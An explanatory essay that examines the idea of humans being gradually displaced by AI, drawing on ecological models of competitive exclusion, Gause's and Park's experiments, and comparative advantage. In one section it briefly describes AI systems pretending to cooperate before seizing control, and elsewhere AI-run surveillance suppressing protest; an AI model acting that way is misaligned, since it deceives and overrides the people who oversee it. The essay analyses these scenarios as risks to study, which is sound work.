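# Gradual displacement of people by AI, judged by the ecology of competition, invasion and delayed extinction

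## The claim that AI could displace people gradually, and what a niche is

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small replacements of people by artificial intelligence (AI), without a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the idea and gave its fullest statement. A company replaces its claims handlers with software because the software costs less, and a ministry automates its tax inspections for the same reason. Neither has decided that people should matter less, but together such replacements could produce a society that people no longer control, even if no AI system seeks power.

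Ecologists have studied comparable losses for about a century. They have measured what happens when two populations depend on the same scarce resource, when people bring a species to a new region, and when a population lingers after losing the habitat that supported it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves compare harmful customs to parasites and call for research into "ecosystem alignment" that might draw on systems ecology. The comparison with ecology is worth testing because ecologists have field data on displacement, which people who forecast the effects of AI mostly lack.

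Displacement is a fall in people's numbers, influence or income from work because AI has taken over what supported it. Any of these losses can happen without the others. For example, a person can lose their wage but keep their vote. Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment comes from switching between these meanings of displacement.

### The argument in five premises

Kulveit and colleagues set out six core claims. Rearranged so that each step can stand or fall on its own evidence, they come to five premises and a conclusion:

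1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they run on human labour and thought.
2. AI becomes a more competitive substitute for that labour and thought in almost every role.
3. As AI replaces people, firms and governments need them less and have less reason to look after them.
4. The controls that people use on purpose, such as voting and choosing what to buy, weaken as well.
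5. A loss of influence in one system speeds up losses in the others.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people would permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes. They add that, if this went far enough, people might be unable even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on premise 1. Kulveit and colleagues use the "alignment" of a society to mean how well it satisfies what people want, and they trace it to two causes. People influence society explicitly when they vote, boycott, strike and donate, and implicitly because nothing gets done without them. In their example, a customer can reliably buy a cup of coffee because she has money, and she has money mainly because she can do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Governments also depend on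 people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police, and they sometimes refuse orders.

Nobody has observed a large society that could do without its people, so premise 1 is hard to test directly. The nearest case is the rentier state, which relies more on oil revenue or other outside income than on taxes. Such governments answer less to their citizens, as premise 3 predicts. They also hand out wealth to keep the loyalty of groups that matter to them, such as elites and the army. Rentier states are therefore decent evidence that citizens lose influence when a government stops needing taxpayers, but much weaker evidence that ordinary people then go hungry. These governments still need human soldiers, so they show only part of what AI might change.

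For premise 2, Kulveit and colleagues contrast AI with the calculator, which took over arithmetic but left people to decide when to use it. AI increasingly makes that kind of decision too. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Firms that insist on close human oversight would then lose business to firms that do not. The change may be less abrupt than this suggests. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in everyday life, expects people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI working alone. If so, some workers would at first pull ahead of others, which would be easy to mistake for ordinary inequality.

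Premises 3 and 4 describe separate losses with the same cause. A strike puts no pressure on an employer who can run the plant without the strikers. Shoppers without wages have less to spend, so their tastes have less influence on what is produced. Elections might continue while politicians rely on AI to advise on laws, draft them and carry them out. A police force with good enough AI might stop a protest before it begins.

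Tom Davidson disputes the economic part of this. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he grants that people would stop earning wages, but points out that some would still own capital, which AI could invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson expects power to concentrate among a few people. He guesses that humans losing all power while AI faithfully does what its owners want is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disloyal AI.

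This is a strong objection to the conclusion as Kulveit and colleagues word it, which covers humanity as a whole. It is much weaker when applied to somebody who owns nothing except the ability to work. One of the paper's authors answered a similar criticism in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, replying that organisations develop and deploy most AI, and that they serve the people nominally in charge of them less than they appear to. An AI could be loyal to a ministry without being loyal to its minister. The two camps disagree mainly about whether heads of government and company boards really control the bodies they lead, and whether they would still do so with AI staff.

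Premise 5 is meant to counter the hope that a healthy state could rescue an unhealthy economy. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone from taxes on AI profits. People keep their incomes but depend entirely on a government that no longer depends on them for taxes. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, the burden has shifted from the market to the state. They also point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence policy and public attitudes.

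Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict. The objection is a little too broad, since Kulveit and colleagues consider checks between systems and explain why they think these could backfire. But they treat organised resistance mainly as something that AI surveillance would suppress. Premise 5 assumes an answer to the empirical question of whether the reinforcing or the restraining feedback is stronger.

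### How this differs from a sudden takeover

In the more familiar story of AI catastrophe, one or more AI systems with their own goals become capable enough to outmanoeuvre people, perhaps after pretending to cooperate, and then seize control. That would take a jump in ability or a coordinated betrayal, but gradual displacement could happen without either, as individuals and institutions follow their ordinary incentives and even if each AI system does roughly what its operator asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that making individual AI systems obey their designers, the main aim of technical safety research, would not be enough to prevent it.

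People can delegate decisions without being disempowered, as they do with doctors, pilots and civil servants, whom they keep the power to dismiss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or permanently damage civilisation, counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. People could meet this definition even if they were numerous and prosperous.

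One of the paper's authors wrote on LessWrong that gradual disempowerment is worth studying in good part because it makes a takeover more likely. The two paths differ in how much warning they give. Davidson argues that people could understand a slow process as it unfolded and respond with better tools than they have today, so work on it can wait. This argument holds only if the damage shows while it is still reversible. But species can persist long after losing what supported them, a delay that ecologists describe as extinction debt.

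### What a niche is

AI can displace people only if they have a place to lose. Ecologists call such a place a niche, though they have never quite agreed on what the word means.

The American zoologist Joseph Grinnell brought the term "niche" into use in 1917, writing about the California thrasher, a brown bird that lives in the dense scrub called chaparral. Its small wings suit the short bursts of flight that the foliage allows, and its colour hides it from predators. *The Ecological Niche* (Justus, 2021) interprets Grinnell's niche as a piece of the environment that a species could occupy or leave vacant. Grinnell took it as self-evident that no two species settled in the same fauna have precisely the same niche. This was an early form of the principle of competitive exclusion, by which the species that makes better use of a shared limiting resource eliminates the other.

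Ten years later the English ecologist Charles Elton used "niche" differently, to mean an animal's place in its community, meaning its relations to food and enemies. Elton wrote that an ecologist who sees a badger should think of its role in the community, much as one thinks of a person's role on saying "there goes the vicar". Ecologists can define a niche in this sense as broadly or narrowly as they like, so a single niche, such as "eater of small mammals", can include several species.

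G. Evelyn Hutchinson's definition of 1957 became the standard one. List every environmental variable that affects a species, such as temperature, moisture or the supply of prey, and call them x₁, x₂, … xₙ. Treat each as an axis. Together they define an abstract space of n dimensions, in which each point is one complete combination of conditions. Then:

- The **fundamental niche** is the set of points at which the species could persist indefinitely if it had no competitors.
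- The **realized niche** is the part of the fundamental niche that the species actually holds with its competitors present.

Only competitors drop out of the first definition. The species that a population needs, such as its prey, remain among the variables.

For human translators in one country, for example, the fundamental niche is every combination of price, subject and deadline at which they could make a living if no machine could translate. The realized niche is the part that remains with machine translation on the market, perhaps court hearings and poetry. Better machines can shrink the realized niche to nothing without changing the fundamental niche. If the machines were withdrawn, the trade could return, provided somebody still knew how to translate.

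A population can also lose its fundamental niche. When a river dries up, the fish die whether or not they have competitors. Kulveit and colleagues describe both kinds of loss in their most extreme economic scenarios, although they do not separate them in these terms. In one scenario, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, which is competition. In another, the economy becomes so specialised for AI that nobody maintains the supply chains that human life depends on, which changes the environment itself. Removing the competitor would reverse the first loss but might not reverse the second.

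Justus doubts that the niche concept explains much. Ecologists identify a species' niche by finding where the species persists, so they cannot then use the niche to explain why it persists. Many ecologists cite Georgy Gause's experiments of the 1930s with competing microbes as the foundation of niche theory, but Justus argues that Gause made little use of the concept and relied instead on equations for population growth. In the debate about AI, "people will lose their niche" likewise adds nothing to "people will fail to hold their position" unless somebody names the resource and explains how people would lose it.

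Humans pose an extra problem because they keep changing the conditions they live in. Hamilton (2025), in *Scaling the human niche*, notes that the fundamental human niche could be identified with the ways of life found in Africa 300,000 to 200,000 years ago, or equally with everything people do today. If the realized niche includes Antarctic bases and the International Space Station, it can be larger than the fundamental one, which Hutchinson's definition rules out. Hamilton concludes that the classic theory may still be useful for a well-defined population at a fixed time and place. A niche can therefore be given a working definition as the set of conditions and resources under which a population can maintain itself, but this is meaningful only once the population is specified.

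### Income, influence and survival

For people and AI there are at least three populations to specify, one for each thing that people might lose.

| Possible loss | Population | Limiting resource | What extinction would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from work | People who live by selling their work | Spending on tasks that either people or AI could do | Nobody can live on earnings from work |
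| Influence | People able to shape, challenge or reverse important decisions | Decisions and offices for which institutions still depend on people | People have lost that ability and have no realistic way to regain it |
| Survival | Human beings | Land, energy, food, water and materials | The last person dies |

Only survival is strictly biological. An occupation persists through recruitment, the entry of new people, and it can disappear without anyone dying if young people choose other work. Elton's idea of a role fits income and influence fairly well, and Hutchinson's conditions for persistence fit survival.

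Income and food supply can rise for everyone at once, but a group's influence over a decision depends largely on how much influence others have. A thousand votes count for less once a million others are cast the other way, whereas a population of birds can persist at a thousand pairs even if another species increases to a million. Kulveit and colleagues make a related distinction between relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but direct less and less of the economy, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

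These losses are still linked. Wages buy food, so losing income from work directly threatens the survival of anyone without savings, family or state support. Public support lasts only as long as somebody with power chooses to pay for it, so it depends on people's influence. The full claim, that gradual replacement at work could end in human extinction, requires people to lose their influence and every form of support as well as their jobs.

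### The case of the aristocrats

Matthew Barnett raised the best-known historical objection in January 2025, in a comment under Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Barnett wrote that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and the usual example is the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. The aristocracy declined as a class, but individual aristocrats were not necessarily worse off, because the world is not zero-sum. People might likewise trade peacefully with AI and be better off while owning a shrinking share of a growing world.

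The facts mostly bear this out for nineteenth-century Britain. According to a history textbook from Macmillan, a few thousand families still owned more than half of the cultivated land in the middle of the century, growing cities kept up demand for its produce, and landowners dominated Parliament for most of the period. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) checked the later history against all the available probate records of hereditary peers, which are official valuations of what they left at death. The peers' average wealth did not fall during the farm depression of the late nineteenth century, either in absolute terms or relative to others. It began to decline seriously only with the Second World War. There were signs of recovery from the 1980s, to Victorian levels in real terms but not relative to other people's wealth.

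So "without becoming poorer" is right for about a century but wrong for the decades after it. The newer peers, many of them ennobled businessmen, started out much richer than the old landed families and lost more, until the gap between the two groups disappeared. The study concludes that post-war politics and taxation did more of the damage than any weakness peculiar to the aristocracy. The peers had lost much of their political power well before then; Parliament curbed the House of Lords in 1911. Their wealth fell after their influence did, partly because of decisions they could no longer block. The records understate what the families kept because they leave out property held in family settlements. A single country also proves little about the usual order of events.

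*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (Millidge, 2025) gives several reasons why aristocrats lost their position despite owning nearly everything. The new wealth took unfamiliar forms, such as factories and railways, and much of it went to newcomers whom landowners could not easily identify and invest in. Managers also knew more than shareholders. The most important reason is that small losses compound. If the original owners lose a fraction ε of their share of the economy in each round of growth, they keep (1 − ε)ⁿ of their original share after n rounds. At a loss of 1% per round, their share halves in 69 rounds; at 50%, which Millidge thinks is nearer to the historical rate, it falls below 1% of its original size in seven.

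By the same arithmetic, Barnett can be right about living standards. If the whole economy grows by a factor of 1 + g in each round, the owners' absolute wealth is multiplied by (1 − ε)(1 + g), so it rises whenever g exceeds ε/(1 − ε). With a 1% leak, the economy has to grow by just over 1% per round, and with a 50% leak it has to more than double. Millidge accepts the point, and thinks people would probably live much better during the transition while their control of the economy fell steeply.

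The comparison is weak because the aristocrats' food and legal protection did not depend on whether the industrialists cared about them. Factory owners were human too, so they needed food from the land, and they wanted courts to enforce property rights because they owned property themselves. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even brutal societies relied on people, and that those that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. An economy run by AI for AI would lack these safeguards. If it had no use for farms or human courts, people's safety would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the AI, or on whatever goals the AI systems had.

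Defenders of the objection can point to pensioners, who live securely without working because the law protects their savings. But the people who make and enforce that law have a personal interest in protecting pensioners, since they have parents and expect to grow old. The British peerage is a favourable case chosen after the fact, as aristocrats elsewhere did not always enjoy comparable protection. A commenter under Millidge's essay lists conquest, land reform and communism among the typical outcomes for old elites in industrialising countries, and adds that observers notice the royals who survived and forget those who did not.

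The objection does not refute the claim that people could lose influence. Its own example supports that claim, since the aristocrats lost control of the country while they owned much of it and could see what was happening. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made the same point about kings in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that they began with absolute power and ended as figureheads. Kings are a weaker example of a gradual and peaceful process, though, because the English beheaded one and drove out another. The objection does show that losing influence does not by itself lead to poverty or death. Millidge says survival would depend on how fiercely AI systems compete with one another and how much the resources they want overlap with the ones people need.

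## Competitive exclusion and the conditions for coexistence

In Millidge's account, survival depends on how intense competition is and how much the competitors' needs overlap. Ecologists have studied both using test tubes and jars of flour. Competitive exclusion requires a shared limiting resource, one whose scarcity keeps a population from growing. Many species still live alongside stronger competitors, and a fairly simple model shows when they can.

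### The Lotka-Volterra equations

The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra in 1926 and the American Alfred Lotka in 1932 published the equations that ecologists still start from. For a native population (1) and a newcomer (2), they are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

- N is the size of a population, and dN/dt is the rate at which it changes.
- r is the growth rate per individual in an empty habitat.
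- K is the capacity, the size at which the population would level off if it lived alone.
- α₁₂ is the effect of one newcomer on the natives, counted in natives. If it is 0.4, ten newcomers slow the natives' growth as much as four extra natives would. α₂₁ is the effect of one native on the newcomers.

The bracketed term is the share of the capacity that is still unused. A population grows when this term is positive and shrinks when the term is negative.

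Suppose the natives have almost disappeared and the newcomers have reached their full capacity, so that N₁ is close to 0 and N₂ equals K₂. The native population then grows at a rate of r₁(1 − α₁₂K₂/K₁) per individual. This is its invasion growth rate, the rate at which a population grows when it is rare and its competitor is established. If the rate is positive, the natives recover whenever they come close to extinction. Coexistence is stable if the rate is positive for both populations. If it is positive for only one, that population eliminates the other. If it is negative for both, whichever population starts with a large enough lead eliminates the other.

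Suppose that the natives have a capacity of 100 and the newcomers 200, that α₁₂ is 0.4 and that α₂₁ is 0.8. At full strength the newcomers take up the room of 0.4 × 200 = 80 natives, which leaves room for 20. The natives' invasion growth rate is therefore positive, at 0.2r₁. The newcomers' rate is positive too, at 0.6r₂. Setting both equations to zero gives the number of natives at which the two populations settle:

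N₁ = (K₁ − α₁₂K₂)/(1 − α₁₂α₂₁) = 20/0.68 ≈ 29

Now let the newcomers' capacity change while everything else stays the same.

| Newcomers' capacity K₂ | Natives' growth rate when rare | Natives at equilibrium | Newcomers at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.60r₁ | 88 | 29 |
| 150 | +0.40r₁ | 59 | 103 |
| 200 | +0.20r₁ | 29 | 176 |
| 240 | +0.04r₁ | 6 | 235 |
| 260 | −0.04r₁ | 0 | 260 |

The natives die out once K₂ passes 250, although neither competition coefficient has changed. Their decline to that point is steady, with about six fewer natives for every 10 units of capacity the newcomers gain. The fact that people work alongside today's AI is therefore weak evidence that they could work alongside AI with a much larger capacity, even if it competed for the same tasks as it does now.

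The ecologist Peter Chesson restated the condition so that overlap and advantage stand apart. For these equations, niche overlap is ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁), which is 0 if neither population affects the other and 1 if, on average, each harms the other as much as itself. The newcomers' advantage, which Chesson calls a fitness ratio, is (K₂/K₁) × √(α₁₂/α₂₁). The two populations coexist if

ρ < fitness ratio < 1/ρ

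In the example ρ is 0.57, so the ratio must lie between 0.57 and 1.77 for both populations to persist. It is 1.41 when K₂ is 200 and reaches the upper limit of 1.77 when K₂ is 250. The natives could also die out with the advantage fixed at 1.41, if the overlap rose above 0.71. So the more alike two populations are, the smaller the advantage one needs to exclude the other, and if they overlap completely, any advantage is enough.

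Mallet (2012), in *The Struggle for Existence*, objects to treating K as a basic property of a population and prefers equations built from growth rates and the effects of crowding. This matters here because a capacity can rise for different reasons. Suppose K₂ rises from 200 to 250 because each newcomer now needs a fifth less food. Each newcomer then also takes a fifth less from the natives, so α₁₂ falls to 0.32 and the newcomers' full demand is still 0.32 × 250 = 80. There are more newcomers, but the natives stay at 29. The natives lose only if the newcomers take more in total. By the same reasoning, AI that needs less energy per task threatens people's energy supply only if its total energy use rises.

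### Gause's test tubes and Tilman's rule

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause tested the theory on *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria. He put 20 *P. caudatum* and 20 of the smaller *P. aurelia* into tubes holding 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution and bacteria that could not multiply there. Every day for 25 days he spun each tube in a centrifuge, drew off the old liquid and added fresh bacteria, which kept the food supply constant. Each day he also removed a tenth of the contents, counted the animals in it and destroyed the sample. He grew each species alone in other tubes.

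Because the species differ in size, Gause compared their volumes. In the simplest version of the experiment, with little food and few waste products, *P. aurelia* living alone levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. A unit of *P. caudatum* therefore used 105/64 = 1.64 times as much food as a unit of *P. aurelia*. In the mixed tubes both species grew until the fifth day, when there were about 25 units of *P. caudatum* and 65 of *P. aurelia*. That is equivalent to 25 × 1.64 + 65 = 106 units of *P. aurelia*, almost exactly the 105 units the food could support. After that, one species could grow only if the other shrank, and *P. caudatum* dwindled. Gause reports that one species entirely displaced the other in every such experiment.

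*P. aurelia* won because it recovered faster from the daily sampling, not because of the difference in food use. Gause's two competition coefficients, 1.64 and 0.61, multiply to 1, which means complete overlap. With those coefficients alone, the equations give no winner, and any mixture that used up the food could persist. But the daily sample removed a tenth of each species' volume, and *P. aurelia*, which multiplied faster, regained its own loss and part of its competitor's.

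The American ecologist David Tilman later worked out a more general rule for such contests. Each species has a minimum resource level, usually written R*, at which it can still replace its losses. The species with the lowest R* wins because it keeps growing after its competitor has stopped, drawing the resource down to a level at which the competitor's population shrinks.

Gause's figures fit this rule if unused capacity stands in for the resource. *P. aurelia*, with a maximum growth rate of 1.12 per day, needed about 9% of the capacity to be free to replace a daily loss of 10%. *P. caudatum*, with a rate of 0.79, needed about 13%. *P. aurelia* could fill the tube until only about 9% was free, which was too little for *P. caudatum* to replace its losses.

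In both the rule and the experiment, displacement depends on turnover. If nobody had removed any animals and none had died, *P. caudatum* would have kept its share. People likewise tend to lose an occupation or a public office to AI when a post falls vacant and nobody recruits a person to fill it, so a low rate of dismissals is poor evidence that people are keeping their share of posts.

The winner also depended on whether food or waste limited growth. The bacteria in these tubes gave off waste that slowed *P. caudatum*. In later experiments without that species of bacterium, Gause and two colleagues found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better. *P. caudatum* then had the advantage if the outcome depended on using food quickly, and *P. aurelia* had it if the outcome depended on resisting waste.

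*P. caudatum* survived in competition with a third species, *P. bursaria*. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook figure of Gause's results, attributes this to diet, since *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast and *P. caudatum* on floating bacteria. Flores, in *Symbology from set theory applied to ecological systems*, adds that *P. bursaria* gathered at the bottom of the tube while *P. caudatum* stayed suspended in the liquid. Flores also describes Tilman's experiments with two diatoms (single-celled algae) that competed for silicate and phosphate. The proportions of the two nutrients determined whether one diatom eliminated the other or both persisted. Two species can share two resources if each is the better competitor for a different one.

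### Park's beetles

Starting in the 1940s, Thomas Park spent about 20 years keeping two species of flour beetle together, *Tribolium castaneum* and *Tribolium confusum*. In the experiments he published in 1948, 1954 and 1957, one species always died out, though not always the same one. According to Flores, in *An axiomatic theory for interaction between species in ecology*, temperature and humidity usually determined which species survived, but in intermediate climates an experimenter could predict only the odds.

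A review, *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology*, also reports that nobody could predict the winner from how well each species did alone in the same conditions. Populations that had won one contest did not win later ones more often. Both findings count against ranking competitors by their separate performance. Testing AI and people separately on the same task has this weakness, since the result may not carry over to a workplace where each changes what the other can do.

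Park's last experiment, published in 1968 with P. H. Leslie and D. B. Mertz, began with every combination of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 adults of each species, which made 25 mixed cultures. Each lived in 8 grams of flour at 29 °C. Every 30 days the team counted the adults and moved all the insects into fresh flour. After 960 days, 24 of the cultures had lost one of the two species, and the remaining culture still had both.

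That culture had started with 4 adults of *T. castaneum* and 32 of *T. confusum*. By day 270 there were fewer than ten *T. castaneum* and more than a hundred *T. confusum*, and the experimenters expected *T. castaneum* to disappear. Instead it persisted at between 10 and 21 adults for nearly a year while *T. confusum* declined, and then both species increased.

Edmunds, Cushing and colleagues (2003), in *Park's Tribolium competition experiments*, think that this could have been real coexistence. Besides eating the same flour, flour beetle larvae and adults eat eggs, and adults eat pupae, including those of the other species. Edmunds and colleagues' model follows larvae, pupae and adults separately. For some strengths of egg-eating, it has three stable outcomes: either species wins if it starts far ahead, and both persist in a repeating cycle if they start at roughly equal numbers. The Lotka-Volterra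 equations cannot produce this combination. The evidence is thin, since it consists of one culture and a model whose values were chosen to be plausible, not fitted to the counts.

There is better evidence that a head start matters. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, starting numbers decide the outcome when each population, once established, can keep the other from growing. Leslie, Park and Mertz estimated that their beetles were in this position. *Priority determines Tribolium competitive outcome in a food-limited environment* later found experimentally that the order of arrival can decide which population wins. An established population can therefore hold off a competitor that would have beaten it from an equal start, if it does the newcomer enough harm. People are established in nearly every occupation and institution, but this protects them only if they can keep AI out, as a profession may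 do when it controls who is allowed to practise.

### Hardin's principle and the problem of testing it

Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summarized the theory as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He meant that if two populations that do not interbreed occupy precisely the same niche in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually displace the other completely. Hardin held that no two species are exactly equal, so one will always multiply faster.

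Hardin illustrated this with an imaginary bank that has two depositors, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates half, taking from each in proportion to what they hold. Eventually the depositor earning 2.01% has all the money. The confiscation doesn't change the ratio between the two accounts, so this outcome is due entirely to the small difference in interest. The ratio grows by a factor of 1.0201/1.02 each year, so it takes roughly 7,000 years to double. This is quick over geological time, as Hardin points out, but the effect is too slow to be useful in a forecast for this century.

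Hardin also argued that no observation can refute the principle in isolation. If one species eliminates the other, ecologists count this as support for the principle. If both survive, they conclude that the niches must differ and look for the difference. Hardin accepted this, and compared the principle to Newton's first law, which physicists also test only as part of a larger theory. He thought the principle was useful mainly because ecologists who accept it must explain every case of coexistence.

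In *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a reply published a few months later, Cole argued that there was little reason to believe the principle as usually formulated, and that such a maxim could lead ecologists to neglect important evidence. Park had written in 1957 that the conclusion "runs the risk of becoming dogma".

Cole's warning also applies to forecasts about AI. A forecaster can explain any outcome afterwards, by saying that people who kept their jobs had found a different niche from AI's, or that people who lost them were in the same one. The exclusion principle is informative only if someone measures niche overlap and competitive advantage before the outcome is known, as Gause did when he grew each species alone.

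Hardin thought economists used the principle constantly without stating it. A firm that doubts it would win an open contest may form a cartel or make a slightly different product, and workers form unions and press for minimum-wage laws. Governments ban monopolies to stop one firm from driving out the rest. Unlike *Paramecium*, people can change the rules under which they compete, so the coefficients in a model of people and AI would depend partly on policy.

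### Slow replacement

Stevenson (2022), in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, used a simulation to measure how long exclusion takes. Foragers moved around a 50-by-50 grid, ate food that grew back, and died if they could not find enough. The species differed only in how readily they bred. In each generation, a resident that was otherwise able to reproduce had a one-in-80 chance of doing so. Stevenson put 100 residents together with ten invaders that had a higher chance of reproducing.

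| Invader's chance of reproducing | Generations until the residents died out (mean of ten runs) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 654 ± 70 |
| 1 in 15 | 1,223 ± 104 |

The smaller advantage nearly doubled the time to exclusion, but the residents still died out. An observer who checked the slower contest after 650 generations would have found both species alive and might have concluded that they could coexist.

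The same thing happens in the worked example. Suppose the natives could grow by about 10% a year in an empty habitat. If the newcomers' capacity is 300, the last natives decline by about 2% a year and halve in 35 years. If it is 260, they decline by 0.4% a year and halve in 173 years. The natives are heading for extinction in both cases. A long period in which people and AI work side by side is therefore consistent with either coexistence or slow exclusion. It is more informative to measure whether people do better or worse where they have already become rare.

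### Plankton, seasons and resources that do not limit

In 1961 Hutchinson, who had given the niche its standard definition, pointed to a case that seemed to contradict the principle. Many species of phytoplankton, the drifting algae of lakes and seas, live together in open water that offers few separate places to live, and they all need light, carbon dioxide and much the same minerals. In summer these nutrients are so scarce that competition ought to be severe. According to Flores, species can't outnumber the limiting resources that support them, yet there seemed to be far more species of plankton than resources. Ecologists call this the paradox of the plankton.

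Hutchinson's explanation was that competition in the water never reaches equilibrium. The best competitor eliminates the others if the environment stays constant for much longer than exclusion takes. But when conditions change at about the same pace as exclusion, the species that was losing in spring may be winning by summer.

However, change does not always help the weaker species. Suppose the number of newcomers in the worked example alternates between 200 and 300, with equal time at each. The growth rate of the rare natives then alternates between +0.2r₁ and −0.2r₁ and averages zero, the same as with a constant 250 newcomers. Fluctuations help the natives only if they bring conditions that favor the natives over their competitors, and if the natives have some way to keep their gains through the bad times.

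Stevenson's foragers coexisted under such conditions, but with a constant food supply the invaders won every time. When Stevenson alternated summers and winters of about 40 generations each, the slow breeders built up reserves in summer and lived on them in winter. The fast breeders nearly died out each winter but recovered quickly when summer returned. In one such setting the two species coexisted for an average of 310,000 generations, and in one of the ten runs both were still present after a million.

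This happened only within a narrow range of season lengths and breeding rates, and either species could go extinct by chance under identical settings. In another setting, the residents fell to a single individual around generation 50,000 but survived for about 100,000 more generations. The fast breeders also benefited from the slow breeders, which took up space and so limited the fast breeders' reproduction. Without competitors, a fast-breeding species facing the same kind of winter died out in all 110 runs because it bred too quickly to save food.

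Space can protect a weaker competitor too. Shirani and Miller (2021), in *Competition, Trait Variance Dynamics, and the Evolution of a Species' Range*, modelled two species spreading across a habitat whose conditions change gradually from one end to the other. Competition could produce a stable border, with each species holding the part that suited it, so exclusion was local and neither species disappeared. Similarly, people who lose all the work in one industry or country will not necessarily lose it everywhere, unless conditions elsewhere are the same.

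The principle also does not apply where the shared resource is plentiful. Two mammals in a forest both need oxygen, but neither leaves the other short of it. *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Savile, 1960) describes arctic plants with extremely similar requirements that often grow together because the severe physical environment frequently overrides competition.

It is easy to pick the wrong resource, though. When Gause grew *Stylonychia*, another single-celled animal, alone in his tubes, it left some of its food uneaten, and its own waste apparently limited its numbers. Both *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum*, which ate the same bacteria, still displaced it every time.

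The Lotka-Volterra equations assume constant conditions, which the sea does not provide, so the paradox of the plankton does not refute them. But it shows that competitive exclusion in a laboratory jar is a poor guide to an open environment with seasons, currents and several scarce nutrients. An economy is at least as changeable as a lake, and its participants can move, learn and invent new kinds of work.

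### What a claim about people and AI would have to show

A forecast that AI will competitively exclude people from paid work, from decisions or from the planet depends on all of the following premises. People could also lose in other ways, for example if an economy run for AI destroyed conditions they need, so a forecast that they will lose could still be true if one of these premises is false.

1. **People and AI depend on the same resource, and it is scarce.** Influence over a particular decision meets this almost by definition, because it is relative. For survival, somebody would have to show that AI's demand for land, energy or water leaves people short.
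2. **AI takes more of that resource from people than it adds.** Some competitors help each other on balance, as the slow breeders helped the fast ones in Stevenson's winters. AI that makes energy or food more abundant could do the same for people.
3. **AI's total demand at full strength exceeds what people can spare.** In the equations this means that α₁₂K₂ is greater than K₁. The forecaster has to estimate how much AI there will be as well as how closely it resembles human labour.
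4. **People go on losing ground when few of them are left.** If the last human translators or judges become more valuable as they become rarer, the decline stops at some lower level, as it does for the 29 natives. Exclusion requires a negative growth rate even then.
5. **People have no refuge.** There must be no task, place or period in which they keep an advantage, no steady arrival of new people from elsewhere, and no way for them to adapt or to change the rules quickly enough.
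6. **The advantage lasts longer than exclusion takes.** A small advantage may need centuries to displace anyone, and the technology, the prices and the laws that produced it would have to stay favourable to AI for all that time.

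## Comparative advantage and the price of human work

The theory of comparative advantage, a standard result in economics, seems to contradict the exclusion principle. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. *P. caudatum* had nothing to offer *P. aurelia*, but people can sell their work to whoever owns an AI system. If the pay is enough to live on, people need not lose their livelihoods to a better competitor.

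### Ricardo's argument

The English economist David Ricardo published the argument in 1817 to explain trade between countries. It has four premises:

1. Two parties each have a fixed amount of working time.
2. They differ in opportunity cost, which is how much of one product a party gives up to make a unit of another.
3. They can trade at any price that both accept.
4. Either can refuse to trade and go on producing for itself.

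Both can therefore end up with more than they would have alone, provided each makes more of the product for which it gives up less.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The AI is far faster at both, but in the time it takes to cook a meal it could write five reports, while a person could write only one. If a meal trades for three reports, a person who cooks for an hour gets three reports instead of the one she could have written, and the AI's owner gets a meal for three reports instead of five.

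Ricardo's argument guarantees only that each party does better with trade than it would alone, so someone who would starve alone can gain from trade and still starve. Premise 4 also assumes that the weaker party keeps the land, tools and fuel it needs to produce for itself. Premise 1 fixes the size of both parties, whereas the size of each population in Gause's tubes depended on how much it could eat. The two theories are compatible because Ricardo explained how two given parties can best divide their work, while exclusion is about whether both will survive.

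### What an hour of human work can earn

If an AI hour costs $2 and the AI cooks 20 meals in that time, each meal costs $0.10. Buyers who think the meals equally good won't pay a person more than that, so a person who cooks one meal an hour can earn at most $0.10 an hour. If scarce computing power raises the price of an AI hour to $200, the maximum rises to $10. Cooking pays the person five times as much as writing reports in both cases, so the comparative advantage is the same. The maximum wage depends on the price of AI, which Ricardo's argument does not determine.

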